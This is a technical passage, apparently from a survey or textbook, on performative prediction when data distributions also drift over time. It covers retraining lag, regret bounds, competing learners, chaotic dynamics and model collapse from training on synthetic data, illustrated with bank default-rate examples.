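A recession or a new law changes the data whatever the bank deploys. Except for the replay method, which needs recorded outside events, the approaches in the last two sections don't allow for this, because they assume that past and present deployments fully determine the data distribution. The simplest fix is to let the distribution map depend on time, writing D_t(θ) for the distribution that deploying θ would produce in round t. The same scoring rule can then produce different data in March and in September. *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese, 2021) and *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) both develop theories of this kind.

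Each round now has its own stable model θ̄_t, the one that best fits the data D_t(θ̄_t). Wood and colleagues let the loss, the permitted models and the sensitivity ε_t change from round to round. If ε_tβ_t/γ_t is below 1 in every round, each round has exactly one stable model, which retraining would reach if outside conditions stopped changing at that point. But conditions keep changing, so the stable model has moved by the time the bank refits once and deploys the result.

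### A target that moves

In the default-rate example without memory, the rate is w + 0.6θ, where w is the baseline and θ is the bank's prediction. The stable prediction is 2.5w. If the economy slowly worsens and w rises by 0.1 points every quarter, the stable prediction rises by 0.25 points every quarter. Each quarter's retraining removes 40% of the gap between the bank's prediction and the current stable one, before the stable prediction rises again. The gap just before each retraining settles at 0.625 points, because retraining then removes 0.25 points, the same amount that each quarter adds.

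The bank never catches up with the target, and it can't tell from its prediction error how far behind it is. Its prediction is only 0.25 points below the actual default rate, because a lower prediction also lowers the default rate. Without feedback, the error and the gap to the target would both be 0.1 points. Feedback makes the gap 6.25 times as large because it multiplies the target's movement by 2.5 and slows the bank's response by the same factor.

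The general argument has the same two parts. Let q be the contraction factor εβ/γ and let Δ be the most that the stable model moves in a round. Retraining multiplies the old distance by at most q, and the movement adds at most Δ, so

new distance ≤ q × old distance + Δ.

Repeating this makes the influence of the starting point vanish and leaves a distance of at most Δ/(1 − q). Wood and colleagues prove a bound of this form for gradient steps. Cutler and colleagues also bound Δ itself. If the data produced by any fixed model shift by at most s per round in Wasserstein distance, then

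Δ ≤ sβ/(γ − εβ).

In the example this gives 0.1 × 2/(2 − 1.2) = 0.25, which is exactly how far the stable prediction moves.

### Starting error, noise and drift

A learner that works from samples must also handle noise. Cutler and colleagues analyse one that draws a single data point under the current model, takes a gradient step of size η, and deploys the result. The sample comes from the current model's distribution rather than the stable model's, which biases the gradient. By the same two bounds as in the convergence proof for retraining, this bias is at most εβ per unit of distance to the stable model, and strong convexity pulls the learner toward that model by at least γ per unit of distance. The net pull is therefore at least κ = γ − εβ.

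Let σ² be the variance of the gradient noise. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared distance to the stable model after t rounds is at most

(1 − κη)^t × (squared starting distance) + ησ²/κ + (Δ/(κη))².

The drift term arises because each step closes a fraction κη of the gap. The gap stops shrinking when the amount closed equals the movement Δ, which happens at a distance of Δ/(κη). The noise term arises because each step adds a variance of η²σ², while the pull removes a share of the accumulated variance proportional to κη.

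Smaller steps average out more of the noise but follow the target more slowly. In the default-rate example, κ = 0.8. If the stable prediction moves by 0.01 per round and σ = 1, the three terms are as follows, ignoring the constant factor.

| Step size η | Rounds to remove 99% of the squared starting error | Noise | Drift | Noise and drift together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21 | 0.313 | 0.003 | 0.315 |
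| 0.063 | 90 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.118 |
| 0.01 | 574 | 0.013 | 1.563 | 1.575 |

The middle row uses the best constant step size, (2Δ²/(κσ²))^(1/3). No step size brings the error to zero. The smallest step in the table would be sensible for a fixed target, but it gives by far the worst result here.

This formula applies only while drift is small relative to noise. When drift dominates, the learner should use the largest step the theory allows, 1/(2L), where L limits how fast the expected gradient changes with the model. In between, the learner can start with large steps to remove the starting error quickly, then shrink them to reach the low error in the middle row. Cutler and colleagues propose doing this in epochs, moving the step size halfway towards its best value after each one, here from 0.25 to 0.157, 0.110 and so on.

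A bound on the average over many runs is of limited use to a bank that goes through a given recession only once. Cutler and colleagues therefore also prove that the bound holds in a single run with probability 1 − δ, if the noise and the drift rarely take extreme values. This version of the bound includes an extra factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The same trade-off appears in more complicated problems. Wood and Dall'Anese (2022), in *Online Saddle Point Tracking with Decision-Dependent Data*, find it when one decision-maker minimises an objective that another maximises. Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, add constraints that change over time and apply their method to power grids whose customers respond to prices. Their error bound has two further terms, one from faulty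 measurements and one from limits that the operator has set too tightly on the multipliers the algorithm attaches to its constraints. The measurement term remains whatever the step size, so an operator can reduce it only with better instruments. In their model the distribution map stays fixed, while costs, constraints and outside disturbances vary.

### A population that reacts only in part

A general D_t(θ) doesn't separate outside change from feedback. Lee and Zrnic do this by treating the data as a mixture:

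D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t.

D is an ordinary distribution map that is the same in every round. P_t is a distribution that changes over time but doesn't depend on the model, and α_t is its share of the data. For example, a fraction α_t of a bank's applicants might never hear about the scoring rule, and their records would change only with the economy. With α_t = 0 this is ordinary performative prediction, and with α_t = 1 all shift is exogenous.

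If the bank changes its model, only the reacting share of the data moves. The sensitivity of the whole distribution is then at most (1 − α_t)ε, and the rest of the convergence proof goes through unchanged. One retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most

(1 − α_t)εβ/γ.

An outside share can therefore make retraining converge when it would otherwise diverge. Take squared loss, for which β = γ, and suppose the reacting group has an average outcome of 1 + 1.5θ. If everyone reacts, retraining diverges. If half the data instead comes from an outside group with average outcome p, the overall average is 0.5 + 0.75θ + 0.5p. The stable model is then θ̄ = 2 + 2p, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by 0.75. If p rises by 0.1 per round, the stable model moves by 0.2 per round, and the retrained model ends up 0.2/(1 − 0.75) = 0.8 behind it.

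Whether a larger outside share helps depends on how strong the feedback is. For a response of 1 + εθ and an outside mean that rises by 0.1 per round, the lag is 0.1α/(1 − (1 − α)ε)², which gives:

| Outside share α | Lag with ε = 0.5 | Lag with ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | diverges |
| 0.4 | 0.082 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When feedback is weak, the outside group mainly makes the target move, so the lag grows as the group's share grows. When feedback is strong, the group mainly dampens the loop, so a bank with ε = 1.5 does best when nobody reacts to its model.

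Lee and Zrnic also bound the movement of the stable model for general losses. Let C be an upper limit on the distance between the outside data and the data that the reacting group produces under the next round's stable model. Then the stable model moves in round t by at most

β/(γ − (1 − α_t)εβ) × (α_t W₁(P_t, P_{t+1}) + |α_t − α_{t+1}|C).

The left term in the bracket is the change in the outside group, weighted by its share. The right term is the effect of a change in the shares, which moves the average even if neither group changes its behaviour. The factor in front is how much feedback amplifies these changes, since the reacting group follows the stable model. In the example the factor is 4, so the movement is 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

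### Regret and path length

When the target moves, a learner's success is easier to judge over a whole run than at the end of it. Regret is the learner's total loss over the run minus that of a comparison. The traditional comparison is the best single model in hindsight, which gives static regret. Suppose a default rate alternates each quarter between 2% and 4%, whatever the bank does. A bank that always predicts 3% has no static regret, although it is wrong by one percentage point every quarter. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of models. If that sequence predicts 2% and 4% in turn, it makes no errors, so the bank's dynamic regret is positive. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls dynamic regret guarantees strictly stronger for this reason.

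No learner can keep up with a comparison sequence that jumps about arbitrarily. The bounds therefore depend on its path length, the total distance it moves, a measure that *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) traces to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich. Lee and Zrnic use the sequence of stable models as the comparison and call the result performative stability regret. If the performative risk changes by at most L per unit change of the model, repeated retraining has a stability regret of at most

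L/(1 − q) × (starting distance + path length).

Here q is the contraction factor for the smallest outside share that occurs in the run. The proof sums the inequality from the moving default-rate example over all rounds. Every round removes at least a fraction 1 − q of the current distance, and the bank can't remove more distance in total than it started with plus what the movement added. So the sum of all distances is at most (starting distance + path length)/(1 − q), and multiplying by L turns this into a bound on losses.

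If the stable model moves by the same amount every round, the path length grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and so does the bound. The average regret per round vanishes only if the movement shrinks toward zero. Lee and Zrnic bound the regret when the outside share shrinks like t^(−b), while P_t may keep changing by a bounded amount. If εβ/γ < 1, the regret grows at most like T^(1−b) for b below 1 and at most like log T for b = 1, and it stays below a constant for b above 1.

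A learner that takes gradient steps using the full expected gradient in every round gets the same kind of bound as retraining. A learner that collects a growing batch of data under each model, and takes many small gradient steps before deploying the next, gets that kind of bound plus a term for sampling noise. This term is of order √T if the batch size grows in proportion to t. To keep the term bounded, the batch size must grow faster than t², so by round 100 each deployment would need more than 10,000 times as much data as the first.

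The exception is the learner that deploys a new model after every data point. Lee and Zrnic's guarantee that its average regret vanishes requires the stable model's movement to shrink faster than 1/t. They leave open whether this condition is necessary or an artifact of their proof. A likely cause is their step size, which shrinks like 1/t. This suits a fixed target, but in Cutler and colleagues' analysis, a learner whose steps keep shrinking falls further and further behind a target that keeps moving.

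A model can have low stability regret and still predict poorly. In the example with two equal groups, the stable model predicts 4 in the round where p = 1. The reacting group then has an average outcome of 7 and the outside group 1, so the prediction is off by 3 for both. Leaving out the variation within each group, as in all the figures here, the squared error is 9. The retrained model lags behind at 3.2, and its squared error is only 5.8 because its lower prediction keeps the two groups closer together. Its stability regret in that round is therefore 5.8 − 9 = −3.2. Both models do much worse than the optimal model, which predicts 0.4 and has a squared error of 0.9.

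### Following the optimal model

Wood and colleagues give an example in which tracking the stable model misses a shift. The loss is θ² + z, and deploying θ produces outcomes z with mean m_tθ. A learner that takes the data as given can only reduce θ², so the stable model is always 0. The performative risk is θ² + m_tθ, which is lowest at θ = −m_t/2. If outside conditions change the strength of the reaction m_t from 1 to 2, the optimal model moves from −½ to −1, but the stable model stays at 0. A learner at 0 has no stability regret, but its loss relative to the optimum rises from ¼ to 1 per round.

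Lee and Zrnic define performative optimality regret, which uses each round's optimal model as the comparison. To bound it they need the performative risk to be convex, and an outside share makes this easier to guarantee. Under the mixture dominance condition from the previous section, the risk curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative

γ − 2(1 − α_t)εβ.

With α_t = ½, the risk is strongly convex whenever εβ/γ < 1, which is twice the range for a fully reactive population. The criterion is conservative, since in the example with ε = 1.5 it gives −1 although the true second derivative is 1.25.

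Their better algorithm deploys two models at once. It picks a random direction, shifts the parameters slightly forwards along it for one half of the population and backwards for the other half, and compares the losses. Both losses come from the same round, so the effect of a recession can't be mistaken for an effect of the model. If the population can't be split, a second algorithm deploys one shifted model per round, as Ray and colleagues do, but this method is much noisier.

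The bounds for these algorithms worsen more with movement than the bounds for stability do. The table omits the dependence on the number of parameters and includes the classical result for convex losses without feedback for comparison.

| Setting | Bound on regret | Average regret vanishes if the path length grows more slowly than |
|---|---|---|
| Two models per round | √T × (1 + path length) | √T |
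| One model per round | T^(3/4) × (1 + path length) | T^(1/4) |
| No feedback, best known algorithm | √(T × (1 + path length)) | T |

The top row has the same form as Zinkevich's original bound for online gradient descent. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) improved that bound to the one in the last row, and *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) cites a matching lower bound. For 10,000 rounds and a path length of 100, the original form gives about 10,000, or 1 per round, and the improved form gives about 1,000. Nobody has shown whether a learner facing feedback could achieve a similar improvement. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classical learner receives the gradient of each round's loss, while Lee and Zrnic's algorithms receive only the losses of the models they deploy.

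When the risk is strongly convex, the two-model algorithm has regret of order log T if the optimum is fixed. If the optimum moves, each movement adds to the regret bound in proportion to the round in which it happens. A shift in round 1,000 adds ten times as much as the same shift in round 100, because the algorithm takes smaller steps in later rounds.

### The credit experiment

Lee and Zrnic tested the stability results in a simulation based on credit card records of 30,000 people. The learner fits a logistic model with 17 parameters to predict default. People raise their scores by changing features such as payments and spending, but they cannot change their age or marital status. To keep the computation simple, they fitted a normal distribution to 1,500 of the records. Deploying the parameters θ moves the distribution's mean for each of the eleven features that people can change by 0.1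 times that feature's parameter.

The outside group has the same spread but its own mean, and it doesn't react to the model. In one version this mean is drawn at random every round, and in the other it is drawn at random once and stays fixed. For each version, the experiments used outside shares of t^(−b), with b between 0.25 and 2, and a constant share of 1. Most runs lasted 2,000 rounds.

When the outside group moved at random, a larger outside share led to more regret, as expected from the path length. Over 2,000 rounds, the shares add up to about 398 for b = 0.25, 88 for b = 0.5, 8 for b = 1 and 1.6 for b = 2, and each unit of outside share lets the stable model jump by a similar amount. The order was clear for retraining and for full gradient steps. With sampled gradients, the shrinking schedules were harder to tell apart, but the constant share of 1 was visibly worse, with regret that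 grew in proportion to time.

When the outside group stayed fixed, the order was reversed and a constant share of 1 did best. The data then do not depend on the model, so a single refit finds the right answer, and that answer stays right. If the share shrinks, the model's effect on the data gradually returns. The difference was again clear for retraining and slight for gradient methods.

Lee and Zrnic explain the second result by saying that the path length is zero when the outside group is fixed. This is exactly true only if that group's share is also constant. If the share shrinks, the stable model moves from the best fit for the outside group to the stable model of the reacting group, and their bound counts this movement through the term |α_t − α_{t+1}|C. But the model makes this move only once, so the path length stays bounded however long the run lasts.

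Independent jumps are also an unusually hard form of outside change, since last round's data contain no information about the next jump. Under squared loss with an outside share of 1, a retrained model predicts the previous mean, which has an expected squared distance from the new mean of twice the variance of the jumps. A bank would halve that error by never retraining and always predicting the long-run average. Economies usually change more gradually, which favours retraining.

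The reaction in the simulation is weak enough that retraining converges even without an outside group. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theory's most surprising prediction, that an outside group can stabilize a feedback loop that would otherwise diverge. In a second set of simulations, with artificial data and a sensitivity of 0.3, the models followed the stable models with a slight lag. In both sets, regret grew somewhat more slowly than the upper bounds, so tighter bounds may be possible.

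### Shifts that a mixture cannot represent

The mixture fits a population in which some people react and others don't, but not an ordinary recession, which affects everybody. When the baseline in the default-rate example rises from 1% to 2%, the default rate goes from 1 + 0.6θ to 2 + 0.6θ. No mixture of 1 + 0.6θ with an outside group produces this, because any outside share above zero would push the coefficient of θ below 0.6. The recession leaves feedback at full strength, so the contraction factor stays at 0.6. Outside change makes retraining easier in the mixture only because some people don't react. When outside change affects people who do react, the target moves and retraining gets no easier.

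A recession can also change how strongly people react. Borrowers with no savings left may be more likely to default when their interest rate rises. For example, the response might become 1 + 0.9θ, which would raise the stable prediction from 2.5% to 10%. In Lee and Zrnic's model, D is the same in every round, and the overall sensitivity (1 − α_t)ε can fall below ε but cannot exceed it.

The more general theory of Wood and colleagues covers this case because it allows ε_t to vary. They simulated a company that charges a fleet of electric vehicles at ten stations. The price at each station rises with the energy the company requests there, and the strength of this reaction follows recorded California electricity prices in five-minute steps. Their bound rose and fell with the actual tracking error, though less closely when the company had to estimate gradients from samples.

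The theorem requires ε_tβ_t/γ_t to stay below 1 in every round, but retraining can recover from a short violation. Suppose the default rate becomes 1 + 1.2θ for two quarters and then returns to 1 + 0.6θ. Retraining raises the prediction from 2.5 to 4 and then 5.8, before it falls to 4.48, 3.69 and back towards 2.5. The bank overprices its loans for several quarters but recovers, which it would not do if the stronger reaction lasted for years.

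None of these models includes memory, and Lee and Zrnic note that the theories with memory treat the environment as fully determined by the history of deployments. These omissions matter most when memory and outside change occur together. If defaults lead to further defaults, the default rate is w + 0.4d + 0.4θ, where d is last quarter's rate. If w again rises by 0.1 per quarter, the stable prediction rises by 0.5, retraining removes a fifth of the gap each time, and the bank ends up 2.5 points behind. Without the memory term it would be only 0.28 points behind, so a bank that used a memoryless theory would underestimate its lag by a factor of nine.

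### Results that hold for any dated map

Much of the theory doesn't depend on the mixture. Lee and Zrnic point out that both kinds of regret make sense for any D_t(θ), and their proof for retraining uses only the contraction in each round and the path length. If every map is ε-sensitive with εβ/γ < 1, the stability regret is at most L/(1 − εβ/γ) times the sum of the starting distance and the path length, whatever causes the movement. Wood and colleagues' bounds on the lag and Cutler and colleagues' bounds on noise and drift are equally general. Cutler and colleagues bound the distance, and if εβ/γ is below ½, they also bound the excess loss, measured on the data that the stable model would produce.

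Without the sensitivity condition, there may be no stable model to track, as in the default-rate example with ε = 1. Optimality also requires the risk to be convex in every round.

A bank would find these guarantees hard to apply. The best step size depends on how fast the stable model moves, but the bank never observes that model, only the data produced by models that lag behind it. It could estimate the drift by keeping one model in place and watching the data change, but it couldn't adapt in the meantime. The estimate would also cover only past drift, so a bound based on quiet years could fail in the quarter when a recession starts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* guarantees stability without any assumption about the map, but only for a random mixture of models.

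Like the replay method, the separation between D and P_t assumes that the learner does not affect outside events. This assumption is false when a rival bank adjusts its own scoring rule in response to the learner.

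## Other deployed models and shared training data

From one bank's perspective, a rival bank's scoring rule is partly an outside change and partly a result of its own actions. The first bank doesn't control the rival's rule, but the rival retrains on borrowers whom the first bank has already affected. Through the rival's new rule, the first bank's actions then partly affect the borrowers it sees a round later.

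Suppose two banks lend to the same borrowers, whose default rate is 1 + 0.3θ₁ + 0.3θ₂. Together the banks have the same influence as the single bank with ε = 0.6, and both settle at a prediction of 2.5%. If the first bank then raises its prediction by one point and keeps it there, the default rate rises by 0.3 points that quarter. The rival retrains, predicts more defaults and charges more, which eventually brings the total rise to 0.43 points. If the first bank treats its rival as an outside influence, it will attribute the extra 0.13 points to bad luck.

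The same mistake leads the first bank to misjudge the effect of a recession. If the baseline rises from 1 to 2, the first bank's stable prediction rises to 3.93% when the rival keeps predicting 2.5%, but both banks end up predicting 5% when the rival retrains too.

### One distribution map per learner

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, give each of n learners its own distribution map,

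D_i(θ₁, …, θ_n),

which is the distribution of the data that learner i receives when the learners deploy the models θ₁ to θ_n. The maps can coincide. Several navigation services all observe the same travel times, which depend on all of their recommendations. Universities, by contrast, each see their own applicants, but those applicants write their applications with several universities in mind.

Stability and optimality both extend to settings with several learners. At a stable equilibrium, every model is the best fit to the data that all the models produce together. At a Nash equilibrium, no learner can lower its performative risk by changing its own model while the others keep theirs. Performative risk includes the effect of a learner's model on its own data, whereas the definition of a stable equilibrium holds the data fixed.

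The biased coin shows how competition affects the difference. If the coin reacts to the average of n forecasters' models, again with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable value of θ is 0.267 for any n. The Nash equilibrium is 0.4 for one forecaster, 0.32 for two and 0.276 for ten. As n grows, each forecaster has less influence on the coin, so each gains less from exaggerating. The forecasts become better calibrated, but everyone's risk rises slightly, from 0.170 with one forecaster to 0.178 with ten, because the forecasters shift the coin's bias less. All ten would do better if they agreed on 0.4. Narang and colleagues leave open how either equilibrium compares in general with the best joint choice.

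### When joint retraining converges

Let ε_i be the most that learner i's data can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in the combined list of everyone's parameters. Suppose also that rivals affect a learner's loss only through the data. Each learner can then refit without knowing anyone else's model. Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining by all learners converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

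√( Σ_i (β_iε_i/γ_i)² ) < 1.

The proof extends the argument for one learner. If two combined models are a distance r apart, learner i's two best fits are at most (β_iε_i/γ_i)r apart. Distances in separate coordinates combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the new combined distance is at most r times the square root above.

If each learner's term is 0.5, two learners give 0.71, three give 0.87 and four give exactly 1, so the guarantee covers three learners but not four. Convergence may be slow even when the guarantee holds. With three learners, up to 24% of the original distance can remain after ten rounds, compared with 0.1% for a single learner.

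Four learners can fail to converge at this point. Suppose four banks share borrowers whose default rate is 1 + 0.25(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄), which gives each bank a term of 0.5. If all four start by predicting 0, they then predict 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable equilibrium exists. If the banks are instead in four different countries, each with a default rate of 1 + 0.5θ_i, the terms are the same and the condition fails again, but every bank converges to 2. The formula uses only how sensitive each bank's data are, and leaves out whose models they are sensitive to.

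*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids the condition by settling for a stable mixture of models, and notes that the condition becomes harder to satisfy as players are added. That is true if the terms stay the same size. But if the banks divide a fixed market, so that the default rate is 1 + 0.6 times their average prediction, each term is 0.6/√n and the square root is 0.6 for any n. A new competitor therefore makes retraining less stable only if it increases the lenders' total influence.

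### Chaotic dynamics

When feedback is too strong, the predictions in the default-rate example grow without limit. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that predictions can also keep changing forever without settling or repeating. Its example is a market in which hedge funds predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions.

In their setting, n agents predict the same outcome with linear models whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. Each agent i's prediction shifts the outcome in the opposite direction by λ_i times the prediction, and L = Σλ_i is the agents' collective influence. In each round, every agent multiplies each of its weights by exp(−η × gradient), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. For any given L, the agents converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough and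 some technical conditions hold. But if there are two features whose variances are large relative to their covariance, then for any common learning rate, however small, the dynamics become chaotic once L is large enough.

Their simulation gives a feel for this. The two features are independent, with variances of 3 and 7, and all agents put the same weight p on the first. Each update is then

p_{t+1} = p_t / (p_t + (1 − p_t) exp(20η(1 + L)(p_t − 0.7))),

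and the stable weight is 0.7. With L = 14 and η = 0.01, the weights starting from 0.2 are 0.53, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.69. With η = 0.05 they are 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and they never settle. Close to 0.7, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). At η = 0.05 this factor falls below −1 once L exceeds about 8.5, and every correction then overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct. The weights can't run off to infinity because they have to stay between 0 and 1.

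Piliouras and Yu prove Li–Yorke chaos, which means there is an uncountable set of starting points where the sequences from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The proof doesn't show that most starting points behave this way, but the simulated weights kept wandering even when the agents estimated their gradients from small samples.

The proof also shows less about competition than the hedge-fund story suggests, because its agents start from the same model and therefore move together, like a single agent with influence L. The theorem covers a single agent too, and the outcome depends on the total influence combined with the learning rate. Competition still makes the problem harder to avoid, because to choose a safe learning rate, a fund must know how much influence all the other funds have.

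### Training on a shared pool

Rival models can also affect each other through their training data. Developers of generative models collect text and images from the web, where people publish what those models produce. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, cite an estimate that AI had generated up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. They also found that the documented training sets of well-known language models overlap substantially.

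The pool thus contains human work and the output of both the developer's earlier models and its rivals' models. No single D(θ) describes it, because the developer would end up with a different pool if it released the same model in a different year. Researchers have had to make simplifying assumptions about the pool, and these largely determine whether they predict model collapse, the deterioration of generative models trained on the output of earlier ones.

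The simplest choice, though an extreme one, is replacement, in which each generation trains only on the output of the last. This fits the notation D(θ), since the data distribution is whatever the current model generates. A model is the best fit to its own output, so every model is stable and nothing pulls it back towards the human data once it has drifted. Sampling error therefore accumulates over generations.

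With accumulation, each generation's output joins the pool and nothing leaves it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two in linear regression. The first generation fits T data points with d features, whose labels come from the true weights plus noise of variance σ². It then produces T new labels from its fitted weights, with fresh noise of the same variance, for the next generation to learn from. With independent features of equal variance, the expected test error after n generations is

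replaced: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulated: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit the first formula to Dohmatob and colleagues.

The difference comes from how much the newest batch counts in each fit. Fitting a new batch alone gives the previous model's weights plus an error e. Under replacement, this is the next model, so each generation adds a full error to the earlier ones. Under accumulation, the new batch is one of n equal batches. The inputs are the same in every batch, so fitting the whole pool is equivalent to averaging the fits to each batch. The previous model is the average of the fits to the first n − 1 batches, so the new batch moves it by only e/n. Squaring this gives the term 1/n².

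A third scheme replaces the pool at each generation with a larger one made only of synthetic data, so that generation n trains on as many points as it would under accumulation. Its error grows like log n. The errors for d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1 are as follows.

| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
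| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

The real data, and not just the amount of data, keep the error bounded, even though they make up only 1% of the accumulated pool by generation 100. Still, the 99 synthetic batches raised the error by 63%, whereas a hundred batches of real data would have reduced it to 0.001.

The experiments mostly agreed with the formulas. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Test loss rose over the generations under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Larger synthetic sets slowed the rise but didn't stop it. Diffusion models for molecules gave a similar result. Variational autoencoders, a type of image model, were a partial exception. When they were trained on photographs of faces, their error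 kept rising slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### Disagreement about what counts as collapse

*Context Collapse* (2026) confirms the regression result in a stronger form. Under replacement, the error diverges with probability one, not just on average, while accumulation almost surely prevents this. The disputes are about what the result implies for other models and what "collapse" means.

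In *Position*, which shares two authors with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. One counts any increase in loss relative to training on real data, while another requires the loss to grow without limit. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. The two groups would also disagree about the regression formula, since its error rises by up to 64% and then stops rising.

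Different kinds of deterioration can also occur together without one causing the other. If each generation fits a normal distribution to samples from the last, the variance shrinks towards zero. The mean also drifts, which makes the distance from the original distribution grow without limit. Someone who measured only that distance might wrongly attribute its growth to the loss of variance.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They expect that accumulating data will prevent a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average loss, but that models will lose some rare content. To show how slow total collapse would be, they use a histogram that each generation re-estimates from D samples of the previous generation's histogram. The expected number of generations until only one outcome is left is proportional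 to D times the entropy of the original distribution. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

Rare content disappears much sooner in the same histogram. An outcome expected to occur once in D samples has a 37% chance of not occurring in the next generation, and under replacement it can then never return. Under accumulation, the original record stays in the pool, but the missing glasses suggest that a model may not learn to reproduce it.

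### How much human data is enough

The protection that accumulation gives in regression doesn't extend to all models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions for which maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, collapses rapidly when synthetic data accumulate, even though it finds the true distribution given enough real data. These families were constructed deliberately, so they don't show that language models behave this way.

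*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that all synthetic samples in the earlier set-ups ultimately derive from one fixed batch of real data. It finds that if developers instead collect new real data in every round, these data prevent collapse when their weight is above a certain threshold.

A later paper, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), examines whether the share of real data can shrink over time without causing collapse. For normal distributions fitted to accumulating data, it gives an explicit condition on the synthetic share of each new batch under which the estimated mean and covariance still converge to the true values.

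A short calculation for the mean shows why such a condition is needed. Suppose the pool consists of t equal batches, its mean is off by e, and a share r_t of the next batch is real. The synthetic part of that batch repeats the error and the real part doesn't, so, apart from new noise, the error becomes

e × (1 − r_t/(t + 1)).

The original error disappears in the long run only if the sum of r_t/t is infinite. A real share r_t that falls like 1/log t is just large enough, but one that falls like 1/t is too small. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports the same failure for a share of 1/t in models of categorical data, even when batch sizes grow like t² or t³. Rapidly growing batches could still make the final estimate better than the first, though it never reached the true value. With no fresh real data, estimates only got worse.

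Convergence can also be too slow to matter. If 10% of every batch is real, the error in the calculation above shrinks like t^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many generations. A fixed 10% guarantees that the mean converges, but no developer will train a thousand generations to benefit from it, which may be part of why researchers disagree about small amounts of human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't stop collapse, and argues on geometric grounds that preventing it takes more human data than earlier work implied.

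These calculations all treat synthetic data as unfiltered samples. In practice, people tend to publish the outputs they like, and developers discard text they consider poor. This selection could add information that the model didn't have, but it could equally remove accurate material that is unusual.

### Learning from rivals' output

A developer learns nothing new by training only on its own output, but a rival's output may contain information missing from the developer's own data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger model K developers that each have private data, share some public data, and retrain on a mixture of these with everyone's latest output, which has weight α. In the linear version of their model, the error stays bounded for any α below 1, under a condition on the developers' features. At α = 1, the variance grows with every generation, as it does under replacement.

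When α is below 1, developers can even compensate for gaps in one another's data. In one calculation, four developers worked with 15 features, but each one's private data covered only 5 dimensions. A small or moderate α brought every developer closer to the accuracy it would have had with all the real data. The gain was larger when the developers' data differed more.

Vu and colleagues then fine-tuned three copies of a language model with 350 million parameters, one on school mathematics and two on different sets of science questions, for 15 generations. Without synthetic data, each model did worse on the others' tasks. With α = 0.5, the models became more alike and improved on each other's tasks until their losses nearly matched. In one example, a model's loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, the same level as the model trained on that task.

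This probably overstates how much developers gain from one another on the open web. The researchers generated the synthetic text from questions in the private datasets, so some of the improvement may come from seeing a rival's questions rather than its model's answers. They also assumed that all newly collected data are synthetic, which makes the web look worse than it is.

It also matters which models train on which others' output. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports experiments in which several models had access to different parts of the real data and trained on one another's output in various patterns. A larger synthetic share generally made the models more alike, but nearly isolated models could become more different as the share grew, presumably because each drifted in its own direction. Differences between models are therefore not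 always a good sign, since they can come from independent errors as well as from different knowledge.

The remedy depends on where a developer's synthetic data come from. If most of the data came from the developer's own earlier models, adding a rival's output may help. But if all developers already draw on the same pool, only new human data will add anything that none of them has. A scraped page usually doesn't record which model wrote it, or whether a person did.

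## Telling the causes of a shift apart from data

Even a bank that knows exactly which model it deployed in each quarter may be unable to tell why its data changed. Suppose it raises a parameter θ, which sets how much extra interest risky borrowers pay, from 1 to 2 to 3 over three quarters, and observes default rates of 10%, 12% and 14%. Suppose also that the rate in quarter t is

a + bθ + ct,

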